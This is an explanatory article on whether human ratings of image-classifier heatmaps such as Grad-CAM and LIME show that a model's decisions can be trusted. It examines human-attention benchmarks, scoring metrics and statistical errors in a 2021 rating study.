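# Do human ratings of heatmaps show whether an image model's decisions can be trusted?

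## Heatmaps, ratings and the argument that leads from them to trust

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a picture-sized grid of scores meant to show how much each region of an image mattered to a model's output. The models discussed here are image classifiers, which sort pictures into named classes such as "dog" or "malignant". Nobody can directly read the millions of learned numbers in a classifier, so researchers commonly use heatmaps to try to show, at a glance, something about how it works. They often check heatmaps by asking people to rate them or to mark the regions they would have highlighted themselves.

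For example, a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a heatmap highlights the dog's face, and a person rates the heatmap 9 out of 10. In a similar study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) showed crowd workers pictures of cats and dogs overlaid with heatmaps and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, "how good" the AI was at explaining the object.

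The 9 means that a person approved of the heatmap. It does not show that the classifier recognises dogs by their faces, which would be a sensible method, or that people can therefore rely on it with the next dog, though both may be true. Mohseni and colleagues point out that they did not ask their raters about trust, and they assumed that the heatmaps reflected the classifier accurately.

### From class scores to a heatmap

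An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class it can predict. A function called softmax usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example from Google's Inception network. For a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, the network's probabilities were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". It therefore wrongly predicted "electric guitar", by a margin of 0.08 over "acoustic guitar".

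That list contains no reasons. A heatmap comes from a second procedure that somebody runs on the classifier afterwards, usually for one chosen class, so the same picture has one heatmap for "electric guitar" and another for "Labrador". There is also no single correct heatmap. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a picture with *d* features has *d* unknown importance scores and only one prediction to derive them from, so infinitely many assignments fit. Importance is also loosely defined. Most people would call a region important if the class score falls when the region is removed, but removing it also damages the picture, and the score may fall because of the damage. Every method has to stipulate what counts as importance, so two methods can disagree about one decision without either being wrong.

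Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, whose stipulation applies inside the network. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the picture in layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts and the grid still preserves their position.

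The procedure starts from the score $y^c$ of the chosen class $c$, before softmax. For every cell $p$ of every feature map $A^k$ it computes the gradient $g_p^k$, that is, how much $y^c$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} g_p^k$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative result to zero (the operation called ReLU):

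$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In an invented example, one filter responds to dog muzzles and has weight 0.5 for "dog", and another responds to cat ears and has weight −0.3. Over the dog's face, the first filter's map has a value of 4 and the second's has a value of 1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and that cell of the heatmap is bright. Over a cat in the same photograph, the values are 0 and 5, so the sum is −1.5 and the cell is dark. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative sums to zero because they want only the features that raise the class's score, and negative regions probably belong to some other class. They report that without this step the map sometimes spreads beyond the object.

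In VGG, a network they used, the resulting grid is 14 by 14. Those 196 numbers are stretched over the whole photograph to make the smooth glow that raters see. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the method highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Selvaraju and colleagues concede, though, that the cat heatmap leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The heatmap shows a location, but not whether the network relied on the stripes, the ears or the outline there. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on methods of this family, that the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change, which need not equal what a region contributed to the score.

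LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, never opens the network. It divides the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and makes many variants in which a random selection of patches is grey. It runs the classifier on every variant and notes the probability of the chosen class. To these results it fits a very simple model, one that gives each patch a weight and predicts the probability by adding up the weights of the patches still visible. The fitting procedure looks for weights $w$ that make this sum small:

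$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for variant $z$, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which patches are visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ counts a variant more heavily the closer it is to the original picture. A cap on the number of patches, ten in the guitar example, keeps the result readable. The patches with positive weights make up the heatmap.

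LIME defines importance by how the classifier's output changes when whole patches of the image are removed, while Grad-CAM defines it by how the output changes when a value deep in the network changes slightly. LIME's simple model approximates the classifier only for images similar to the one being explained, and it can fail even there if the classifier behaves too irregularly. Patches also can't express some behaviour, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

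### Attention weights

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, whose attention weights seem to provide a ready-made heatmap. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. The original design adds a class token and computes the final scores from it. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. Plotting the last layer's weights between the class token and the patches produces an overlay that looks like a heatmap.

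These attention weights are part of the computation, so nobody has to estimate them, but that does not mean they explain the decision better than Grad-CAM or LIME. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explain why in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a comparison of heatmap methods on a breast-MRI classifier. Raw attention shows only part of how information moves through the network, and it is not tied to any output class. A weight records how much of a patch went into a mixture, but later layers may turn that material into support for "dog", support for "cat", or nothing. The photograph of the cat and the dog has a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each class but only one set of attention weights.

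Attention rollout addresses the partial view by following the mixtures through all the layers. In the form given by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, it starts from $R_0 = I$ and computes

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

where $A_L$ holds the averaged attention weights of layer $L$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each token that bypasses the mixing. The row belonging to the class token is the map. Rollout remains blind to class, and Poolpol and colleagues describe it as empirically motivated, without a theoretical justification. It also needs a class token that attends to the whole picture, which only one of the seven transformer variants in the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues had.

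Grad-CAM also runs on transformers if the patch tokens are arranged back into a grid and treated as feature maps, but good results on convolutional networks are little guarantee of good results on transformers. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that how the methods rank on convolutional networks does not reliably carry over to transformers. This matters for older rating studies such as that of Mohseni and colleagues, who used a convolutional network.

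Some papers call any heatmap an attention map. A human-attention mask, however, contains no information about any network. Researchers make it by pooling the regions that several people marked as most important for recognising an object.

### Plausible, faithful, trusted, trustworthy

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished between the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it agrees with what they would have marked. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. The paper is about language software, but most of the problems with heatmap ratings involve the same distinction.

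A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still be rated badly, or be unfaithful and rated well. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leashes, a faithful heatmap highlights the leash, and people rate it badly. An unfaithful method that tends to highlight the middle of the photograph highlights the dog, and people rate it well. The second heatmap is more dangerous because it hides a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training pictures but has no proper connection to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees software's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst case, they suggest, may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the software.

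They also argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary", and human-made answer keys introduce the same bias because they record what the model should have done. This applies to both ratings and human-attention masks. Plausible heatmaps may still be faithful more often than implausible ones for some methods and models, but someone would first have to show this without relying on ratings.

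Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty, that a system will help its users. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) states that trustworthiness "is a property and not an attitude". Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the model deserves that trust for a given use. For example, a dog classifier that is right 95 times in 100 is good enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too unreliable for steering a car around dogs. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in service.

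In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision judged 60 heatmaps each, rating on a five-point scale how far they agreed that "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." These ratings measure how much the students trusted the classifications. Whether the classifications deserved that trust depends on how often they were right and on how the model performs on pictures the students never saw.

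### Where ratings stand among the ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, whose names are still used. One level, application-grounded evaluation, gives explanations to people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether they catch more errors. The proper comparison is with explanations that human colleagues write. This level is the most expensive and gives the strongest evidence, because it tests explanations in the task the system is meant for.

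Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the picture and the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead computes a stand-in for an explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the stand-in, when the method is still immature, or when experiments with people would be unethical.

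Rating a dog heatmap from 1 to 10 is a human-grounded evaluation. It resembles the easiest task on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list, choosing the better explanation, which they call a basic test of face validity. A heatmap's looks alone are less help when people must predict the model's output. Scoring heatmaps against a stored human-attention mask is a mixed case because people made the mask but take no part in later comparisons. The mask is therefore a proxy, and its link to real use still needs proof. Doshi-Velez and Kim insist on such links and say that simplified tasks must preserve what matters in the real one.

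Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128 (0.7%) had run a human study. A rating study therefore does more than most of the field, which may partly explain why people seem to give its results so much weight.

### The argument in four steps

Authors rarely spell out how they get from the 9 out of 10 to a model that people may rely on. Ribeiro and colleagues came close. Their heatmap for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which struck them as natural, and they concluded that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". The same reasoning is still used where the stakes are much higher. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines drone video and body sensors to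 help medics judge casualties on a battlefield. They use Grad-CAM to see whether the model responds to meaningful regions, as support for its trustworthiness.

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Ratings measure how well the highlighted regions match the evidence that matters for the task.
2. The heatmap shows what the model used.
3. So a well-rated model uses the right evidence.
4. A model that uses the right evidence decides reliably.

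If all the steps hold, a model whose heatmaps are rated highly decides reliably, and is trustworthy to that extent. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises that experiments can test. Step 3 is supposed to follow from steps 1 and 2, but that inference is weaker than it seems.

In the dog example, step 1 is false if the rater gave a 9 because the glow looked tidy or because the label was correct. Step 2 is a claim about faithfulness, and the rating provides no evidence for or against it. Even if both steps are true, step 3 can fail, because when the glow covers the face, the network may be responding to the texture of the fur there or to a collar at the edge of the glow. Step 3 also generalizes from some heatmaps to the whole model, and the next thousand photographs may look quite different.

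The guitar is a small counterexample to step 4. The network responded to the fretboard, a sensible part of a guitar to use, and still named the wrong instrument. One error does not show that a model is unreliable, but the breast-MRI classifier of Poolpol and colleagues is stronger evidence that sensible heatmaps can accompany unreliable decisions. Most of the class-specific heatmap methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, as a radiologist would want, but the classifier found only 53% of the malignant cases in the test set.

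Even if the four steps have exceptions, a high rating could still be some evidence that a model is reliable. This weaker claim is reasonable, but it requires reliable models to earn high ratings more often than unreliable ones do. Suppose reliable models get a high rating 90% of the time and unreliable ones 80%, and that either kind is equally likely before the test. A high rating then raises the probability that the model is reliable from 50% to about 53%. Each step that sometimes fails brings the two rates closer together, so how often the steps fail matters as much as whether they can fail.

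Whether heatmaps lead people to trust a model the right amount is a separate question, and they could succeed or fail at this whether or not the four steps hold. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system for text that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would always misrepresent how the model works. Conversely, a faithful heatmap of a good model may leave people trusting the model too much or too little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, treat the match between people's trust and a system's actual performance as something to measure in its own right.

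## What a human-attention benchmark measures

Step 1 of the argument assumes that somebody knows which parts of a picture matter as evidence. A human-attention mask is an attempt to record that knowledge once, so that researchers can score any number of heatmaps against it without collecting new ratings. Mohseni and colleagues published a benchmark of such masks with their rating study, and several of their design choices affect what a good score means.

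### From ten outlines to one mask

For the first version of the benchmark, described in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten people each annotate the same 100 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a tablet and stylus. They asked each person to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which nobody could recognise it. These are different requests, because a cat's face may be the most important area, but most people can recognise a cat from behind.

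The 2021 version covers 100 ImageNet pictures and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC, another standard collection, with 50 for each of its 20 classes. Crowd workers now did the annotation, with ten workers per picture. Their instructions were to select the regions "most representative" of the object, and the prompt in the drawing tool was to lasso the "salient area(s)" that explain it. The request no longer mentioned recognition, and a worker shown a dog could reasonably select either its head or the whole animal.

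Pooling turns the ten outlines into shades of grey, lighter where more workers selected a pixel. If seven of the ten included it, its value is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shade does not show how important any of them thought the pixel was. For example, if five workers outline the head and five trace the whole dog, the body gets 0.5, although nobody considered it half as important as the head. Finally, Mohseni and colleagues trimmed every mask to the object's exact outline, which two of them had drawn, to remove background that workers had included by drawing unsteadily.

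The main strength of the design is that annotators never see a heatmap. Mohseni and Ragan point out that a rating applies to only one explanation, and that seeing the explanation may bias the rater. Masks avoid both problems and can be used to evaluate any explanation method.

Mohseni and colleagues assume that the heatmaps are faithful and do not ask about trust. They also warn that annotations from crowd workers on a generic task may not apply to other tasks or other kinds of user. However, in the online repository where they share the masks, they introduce them by discussing people's need to trust machine learning, so a reader who starts there could easily read too much into a good score.

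### The error score on a small grid

To score a heatmap, Mohseni and colleagues rescale it and the mask to a common range and take the mean absolute difference per pixel:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i - m_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the picture, and $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the values of the heatmap and the mask at pixel $i$. A heatmap identical to the mask has an error $E$ of 0. The reported quality is $1 - E$.

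Suppose the picture is a 4-by-4 grid of pixels and the object fills two of them. All ten annotators selected only those two, so the mask is 1 at both and 0 at the other fourteen. Four heatmaps would score as follows.

| Heatmap | Missing on the object | Spilled on the background | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One background pixel at full strength | 2 | 1 | 3/16 |
| The whole object, plus six background pixels at half strength | 0 | 3 | 3/16 |
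| Nothing at all | 2 | 0 | 2/16 |
| Every background pixel and none of the object | 2 | 14 | 16/16 |

The first heatmap misses the object completely, yet it has the same error as the second, which covers the object completely. An empty heatmap has a lower error than either. Rescaling normally makes the brightest pixel 1, so an empty map would not occur, but the example shows that maps that highlight little score better when the object is small.

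Mohseni and colleagues state that a heatmap with no overlap with the mask has an error of 1. This is true of the last row, where the heatmap is the exact reverse of the mask, but the first row also has no overlap and its error is 0.19. In general, if the object fills a share $s$ of the picture and a heatmap at full strength fills a share $t$ somewhere else, the error is $s + t$. A heatmap that is as large as the dog and entirely in the wrong place fails equally whatever the dog's size, but its score changes. If the dog fills 5% of the photograph, the error is 0.10 and the reported quality is 0.90. If the dog fills 40%, the error is 0.80 and the quality is 0.20.

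A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the object, and an average over many pictures mixes the quality of the heatmaps with the size of the objects. One way to correct this is to divide the same sum by the total brightness of the two maps instead of the number of pixels. Any heatmap without overlap then has an error of 1, and the first two rows of the table get different errors, 3/3 = 1 and 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Mohseni and colleagues also examine heat outside the object and missing heat inside it separately, which would distinguish the two heatmaps too.

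They had a good reason for avoiding the more common measure, intersection over union. It marks the heatmap pixels above a threshold, then divides the area shared by the marked region and the object by the total area they cover. The score is always 0 when there is no overlap, whatever the size of the object, but the choice of threshold can determine the score. At a threshold of 0.6, the second heatmap in the table keeps only the two object pixels and gets a perfect 1, while at 0.4 it keeps all eight pixels and gets 2/8.

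### When the background is good evidence

The mask is cut along the object's outline, so it is zero everywhere outside the object. Any use of the background therefore counts as error, even where the background is good evidence. For example, a grey smudge on the horizon is recognisable as a boat largely because it sits on water. If a classifier uses the water and a faithful heatmap highlights it, the heatmap scores lower. Even if all ten annotators had deliberately included the water, the cut would have removed it along with any accidental marks.

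*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new heatmap method and tests it partly on VOC pictures, explains why no annotation can fully solve this. People can mark where an object is, but they can't mark what a model relied on, because that is internal to the model and may not match the marked region. A faithful heatmap of any classifier that uses context therefore gets a lower location score.

A strict evaluator might welcome the penalty, since a classifier that relies on water as a shortcut would fail on a boat parked in a driveway. But the score penalizes every use of context, and whether using context is a mistake depends on the task and the pictures the classifier will later classify.

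### Masks compared with plain outlines

Collecting ten annotations per picture is expensive, and many collections already come with object outlines. To test whether human-attention masks add anything to these outlines, Mohseni and colleagues made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 VOC pictures of cats and dogs, using the convolutional network VGG-19. They scored each heatmap once against the human-attention mask and once against the outline, which counts every pixel of the animal as 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so either one accounts for about 80% of the variation in the other.

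Part of that agreement arises because the mask and the outline are both zero on the background, so heat there adds the same error to both scores. The mask and the outline can differ only inside the animal, where annotators favoured the face and the outline gives the tail as much weight as the eyes.

Mohseni and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores, with a slope of 0.896 and an intercept of 0.48. It differed significantly from the line on which the two scores would be equal, so they concluded that the masks contain additional information. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because filling each outline with random shades of grey would also make the scores differ from the outline scores, even though the shades carry no information. The intercept may be a misprint, because the line predicts scores above the maximum of 1 once the other score passes 0.58.

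The rating experiment in the same paper gives better support for the masks. People's ratings agreed somewhat more closely with the mask scores than with the outline scores, which makes the masks a better record of what people like to see highlighted. For heatmaps of cats and dogs, though, outlines seem to produce mostly the same rankings as masks. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with vision transformers or other newer classifiers.

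### Markings that somebody else has to use

This procedure doesn't check whether the regions people mark are enough to recognise the object. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, built such a check into VQA-HAT, a dataset for models that answer questions about pictures. Workers saw a blurred picture, a question and its answer. They rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. A second group of people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% when the whole picture was sharp.

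Das and colleagues tried two other designs first. When workers did not know the answer, the second group's accuracy was lower, at 75.2%, partly because workers stopped too early. For example, some sharpened only two of three players when the question was how many there were. When workers saw the sharp original beside the blurred copy, accuracy was lower still, at 71.2%. These workers had to imagine what a person without the original would need, which Das and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. This least accurate design is also the closest to the task of Mohseni's annotators, who saw a sharp picture and knew what was in it. The loss may be smaller for them because naming a dog is easier than answering an arbitrary question, but no second group tested this.

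Even a successful check shows only that the marked region is sufficient, and every larger region that contains it is sufficient too. Das and colleagues consider finding the smallest sufficient region an ill-posed problem at the level of pixels, because one can black out random pixels almost anywhere and people can still do the task. A picture may have no single correct mask.

VQA-HAT also shows that a heatmap can easily agree with people's maps for the wrong reason. Das and colleagues measured agreement by ranking the cells of a 14-by-14 grid from most to least important and correlating the ranks. The average correlation was 0.623 between two people's maps and 0.264 between the best model's attention map and people's. A program that predicts where people look when viewing a picture freely, and isn't given the question, scored 0.497, and a simple map of the picture's centre scored 0.458. The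 centre map scores well because photographers put important things in the middle and people ask questions about them. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that resembled the centre map, the best model's score fell to 0.114 and the eye-movement program's to −0.063.

A score on such a benchmark therefore means little without a control heatmap for comparison, and Mohseni and colleagues report none for their masks. Researchers still use VQA-HAT to evaluate much newer models. *GLIMPSE* (2025) used it to score heatmaps for Qwen-VL 2.5, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, keeping only questions with maps from at least three people. Agreement with these maps is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), a model's attention scored 0.32 for agreement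 with the human maps when its answers were correct and 0.31 when they were wrong.

The largest collection of human importance maps for object recognition comes from a game called ClickMe, which *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes its predecessor, Clicktionary, which paired two players online. One uncovered small patches of a hidden picture and the other tried to name the object. Averaging the patches over many pairs gave an importance map. Matching players was too slow to produce more than a few hundred maps, so ClickMe replaced the guesser with a neural network. The player sees the picture and its category name and paints the most informative parts, while the network classifies the object from those parts alone. A round ends when the network recognises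 the object or after seven seconds.

ClickMe's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. That is an average of fewer than three maps per picture, compared with ten annotators in Mohseni's benchmark. In 47% of rounds, the network did not recognise anything, but Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from those rounds too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore rates the 200 Clicktionary maps it uses as more reliable than the ClickMe maps.

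Linsley and colleagues tested the maps by flashing partly hidden pictures at 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. Participants who saw the regions favoured by ClickMe players reached their best performance once 40% of those regions were visible, which was 6% of the picture. Another group saw regions chosen using data on where people look when they have no task, and needed the full picture to do as well. The ClickMe regions are evidently useful for recognising animals.

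ClickMe maps are also narrow. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the fronts of vehicles. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) notes that the maps mostly stay on the object and ignore context. They do so even though nobody trimmed them to the object's outline, so Mohseni's trimming may usually remove little that people wanted to keep, at least in photographs with one prominent object. The paper also found a trade-off between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with ClickMe maps, so agreement cannot stand in for accuracy.

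ClickMe players already know an image's category and choose, under time pressure, which parts to show a partner. Those parts are enough for recognition, but players may rely on other things, such as the general layout of a scene, when they recognise an object unprompted. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses ClickMe, but goes too far in calling it "a direct measure of the visual evidence humans rely on for recognition".

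Eye tracking doesn't rely on people deliberately choosing what to mark, but gaze varies with the task and the person. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports gaze recordings from 49 people across 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what one person in it was paying attention to. People looked at different places depending on the task, so a single mask per picture cannot be right for both. Gaze also differed a great deal between people doing the same task, with an average correlation between two people of about 0.27 for one task and 0.25 for the other.

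Because people's gaze patterns agree only weakly with each other, a model can come close to the human level with a low correlation. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models, and the best one's attention had a correlation of 0.24 with human gaze on one task, which is 89% of the agreement between people. Its maps were also diffuse and changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. The models whose attention was sharper and changed more with the task matched human gaze less well. A model can therefore get a high alignment score with maps that only roughly show where people tend to look.

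*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested whether models whose heatmaps match where people look are easier for people to interpret. It found no significant correlation (0.14 on one measure of interpretability, and 0.21 and 0.30 on two versions of another). The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of about six models, so the study could have missed a real correlation.

### Benchmarks with substitutes for human judgement

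*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight datasets for scoring heatmaps, with tasks ranging from telling natural scenes from urban ones to finding lung nodules on CT scans. In five of them, people marked the evidence. For the nodules, the marked region is the area at least half of the radiologists agreed on, which is a far better reference for that task than crowd workers could draw. The other three, on pets, actions and everyday objects, use cut-outs of the foreground as "proxies" for human explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a cut-out mirrors what an annotator would point to. This holds only roughly, because ClickMe players and Mohseni's annotators preferred faces.

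*Saliency-Bench* scores each heatmap in three ways. Intersection over union measures how much the heatmap overlaps the marked region. The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel falls inside that region. The faithfulness test adds the highlighted pixels to a blank image, brightest first, and records how quickly the classifier becomes confident. These scores can rank the same method very differently. On pictures of men and women, with the network ResNet-18, a method called Integrated Gradients had the best overlap of the six methods tested (0.34), but the worst result in both the pointing game (0.21) and the faithfulness test (0.36, compared with 0.85 for the best method).

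Other benchmarks store ratings instead of regions. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, PASTA, which contains 633,000 ratings of explanations for 1,000 pictures. The explanations come from 20 methods, 14 of which produce heatmaps. The other six list named features such as "muzzle" or "wheel". Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. Although the dataset is large, all the ratings come from 24 annotators aged 19 to 37 who live in India.

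One question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the class, and another was whether it could be trusted. The average answers were almost identical, at 2.83 and 2.82. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the annotators were trained and met weekly with the researchers. They seem to have judged an explanation trustworthy when it resembled their own, which is a judgment of plausibility. The question was also about trust in the explanation, and trusting the classifier would require a further inference.

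Kazmierczak and colleagues then compared the ratings with computed measures of faithfulness, which are based on how much the prediction changes when the highlighted or unhighlighted pixels are altered. For these two questions the correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.11, so a PASTA rating carries almost no information about faithfulness as these tests measure it. Fifteen of the annotators also drew boxes around the parts they considered helpful. Of the four heatmap properties examined, only the amount of heat inside a person's box showed no correlation with the ratings. If that holds more widely, marking regions and rating heatmaps measure different things.

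Because new ratings are expensive, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to predict them. On pictures and methods it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the actual ratings for the questions about agreement and trust, but only about 0.2 for the other four. For the agreement and trust questions, a single annotator's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the most common of the five annotators' answers, which is slightly inflated because the annotator's own answer is one of the five. The researchers also used the predicted rating to guide a heatmap method. When they optimized only for the predicted rating and ignored the classifier, the heatmaps began to highlight invented regions and leave out real ones.

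*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses general-purpose models, without special training, to grade heatmaps from 0 to 5. In the better of two set-ups, the grades from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini correlated with human scores at 0.50 and 0.54. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may match people more closely. The paper treats the lower correlations of three established measures, all 0.35 or below, as a weakness. But at least one of those measures, which deletes and inserts highlighted pixels, tests faithfulness, and it would do so poorly if it simply reproduced what people like. An automatic grader that matched human scores perfectly would have all the limitations of those scores.

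## What people judge when they rate a heatmap

A mask shows what people mark when they haven't seen a heatmap. If step 1 of the argument holds, people who see a heatmap should rate it highly when it fits the mask and badly when it doesn't. Mohseni and colleagues tested this in 2021 with Grad-CAM heatmaps of 100 cat and dog pictures. They had already scored these heatmaps against masks and outlines.

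### Two hundred raters and 100 heatmaps

The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each 20 cents to rate 14 pictures from 1 to 10. Everyone saw the same four pictures first, as practice and an attention check. Excluding those ratings left 2,000, or about 20 per heatmap. The request was: "Please rate 'how good' the AI is explaining the 'object' in this image", with the name of the animal in place of "object".

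The instructions described the heatmaps as showing "what parts the AI used to make its classification decision", so the workers had to take step 2 for granted. They could also interpret "how good" in different ways. One worker might judge how much of the dog the heatmap highlighted, while another might judge how clever the AI seemed.

The ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with the mask scores and 0.268 with the outline scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings share 18% of their variation with the mask scores and 7% with the outline scores. Even the mask scores are of little practical use for predicting ratings, because the errors would be only about 10% smaller than those from guessing the average rating every time.

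This is weak support for step 1, because more than four fifths of the variation in the ratings must come from something else. Some of it is probably noise. Some arises because the scores depend on the size of the animal as well as the quality of the heatmap, and raters have no reason to take size into account. A better score might match the ratings more closely. No newer study appears to have repeated the experiment with vision transformers.

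### Problems in the statistics

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that ratings give significantly different results from both kinds of score. Their evidence is that straight lines fitted to the data have slopes of 0.428 for the masks and 0.313 for the outlines, well below the slope of 1 that identical measures would give. But the slope of a fitted line is

$$b = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $s_y$ and $s_x$ are the spreads of the two measures. If the spreads are equal, the slope is simply the correlation. A slope below 1 then says only that the correlation is imperfect, which the correlation itself had already shown. A rating of 7 out of 10 and a pixel score of 0.7 have no common unit either, so there was never a reason to expect them to be equal.

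The p-values are a more serious problem because they cannot both be right. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none. For a fixed number of pictures, a larger correlation always has a smaller p-value. But the paper gives 0.002 for the larger correlation and less than 0.001 for the smaller one, although both come from the same 100 pictures. The correct values would be about 0.00001 and 0.007.

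The paper may have printed the intercept of the line for the outlines, 0.268, in place of the correlation. In its two other comparisons, the correlation equals the slope (0.896 and 0.428), and the slope for the outlines is 0.313. If the correlation was really 0.313, its p-value would be 0.0015, which rounds to 0.002, and the two printed p-values would be correct but in the wrong order. This is a guess, though it fits all the figures. The correction would raise the share for the outlines from 7% to about 10%, which is still small and below the share for the masks.

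### The errors that raters forgive

No worker gave any heatmap less than 3, although several heatmaps scored below 0.3 against both the masks and the outlines. Those heatmaps marked only one animal in pictures that contained more than one. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that the workers were not paying attention. But the ratings may have been reasonable, since one dog is enough to make "dog" the right label, and a heatmap that marks one of two dogs can adequately explain it. In either case, an average rating of 6 is less favourable than it looks, because nobody rated any heatmap below 3.

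Mohseni and colleagues then collected ratings of LIME heatmaps for the same pictures and classifier. LIME heatmaps look blocky because they are made of patches, while Grad-CAM heatmaps look smooth. They report that workers rated the LIME heatmaps lower than the mask scores justified, and they consider this a possible bias towards a smooth appearance.

The direction of this bias is uncertain because the evidence for it, two lines relating the ratings to the error, may be mislabelled. The line labelled LIME has a slope of −0.428 and an intercept of 0.789, and the line labelled Grad-CAM has a slope of −0.607 and an intercept of 0.947. But the earlier Grad-CAM line, which related the ratings to quality, had a slope of 0.428 and an intercept of 0.210. Quality is 1 minus the error, so the same line for the error has a slope of −0.428 and an intercept of 0.790, which is almost exactly the line labelled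 LIME. If the labels are swapped, LIME heatmaps had larger errors than Grad-CAM heatmaps with the same rating over most of the scale, and the workers rated LIME's blocky style more generously.

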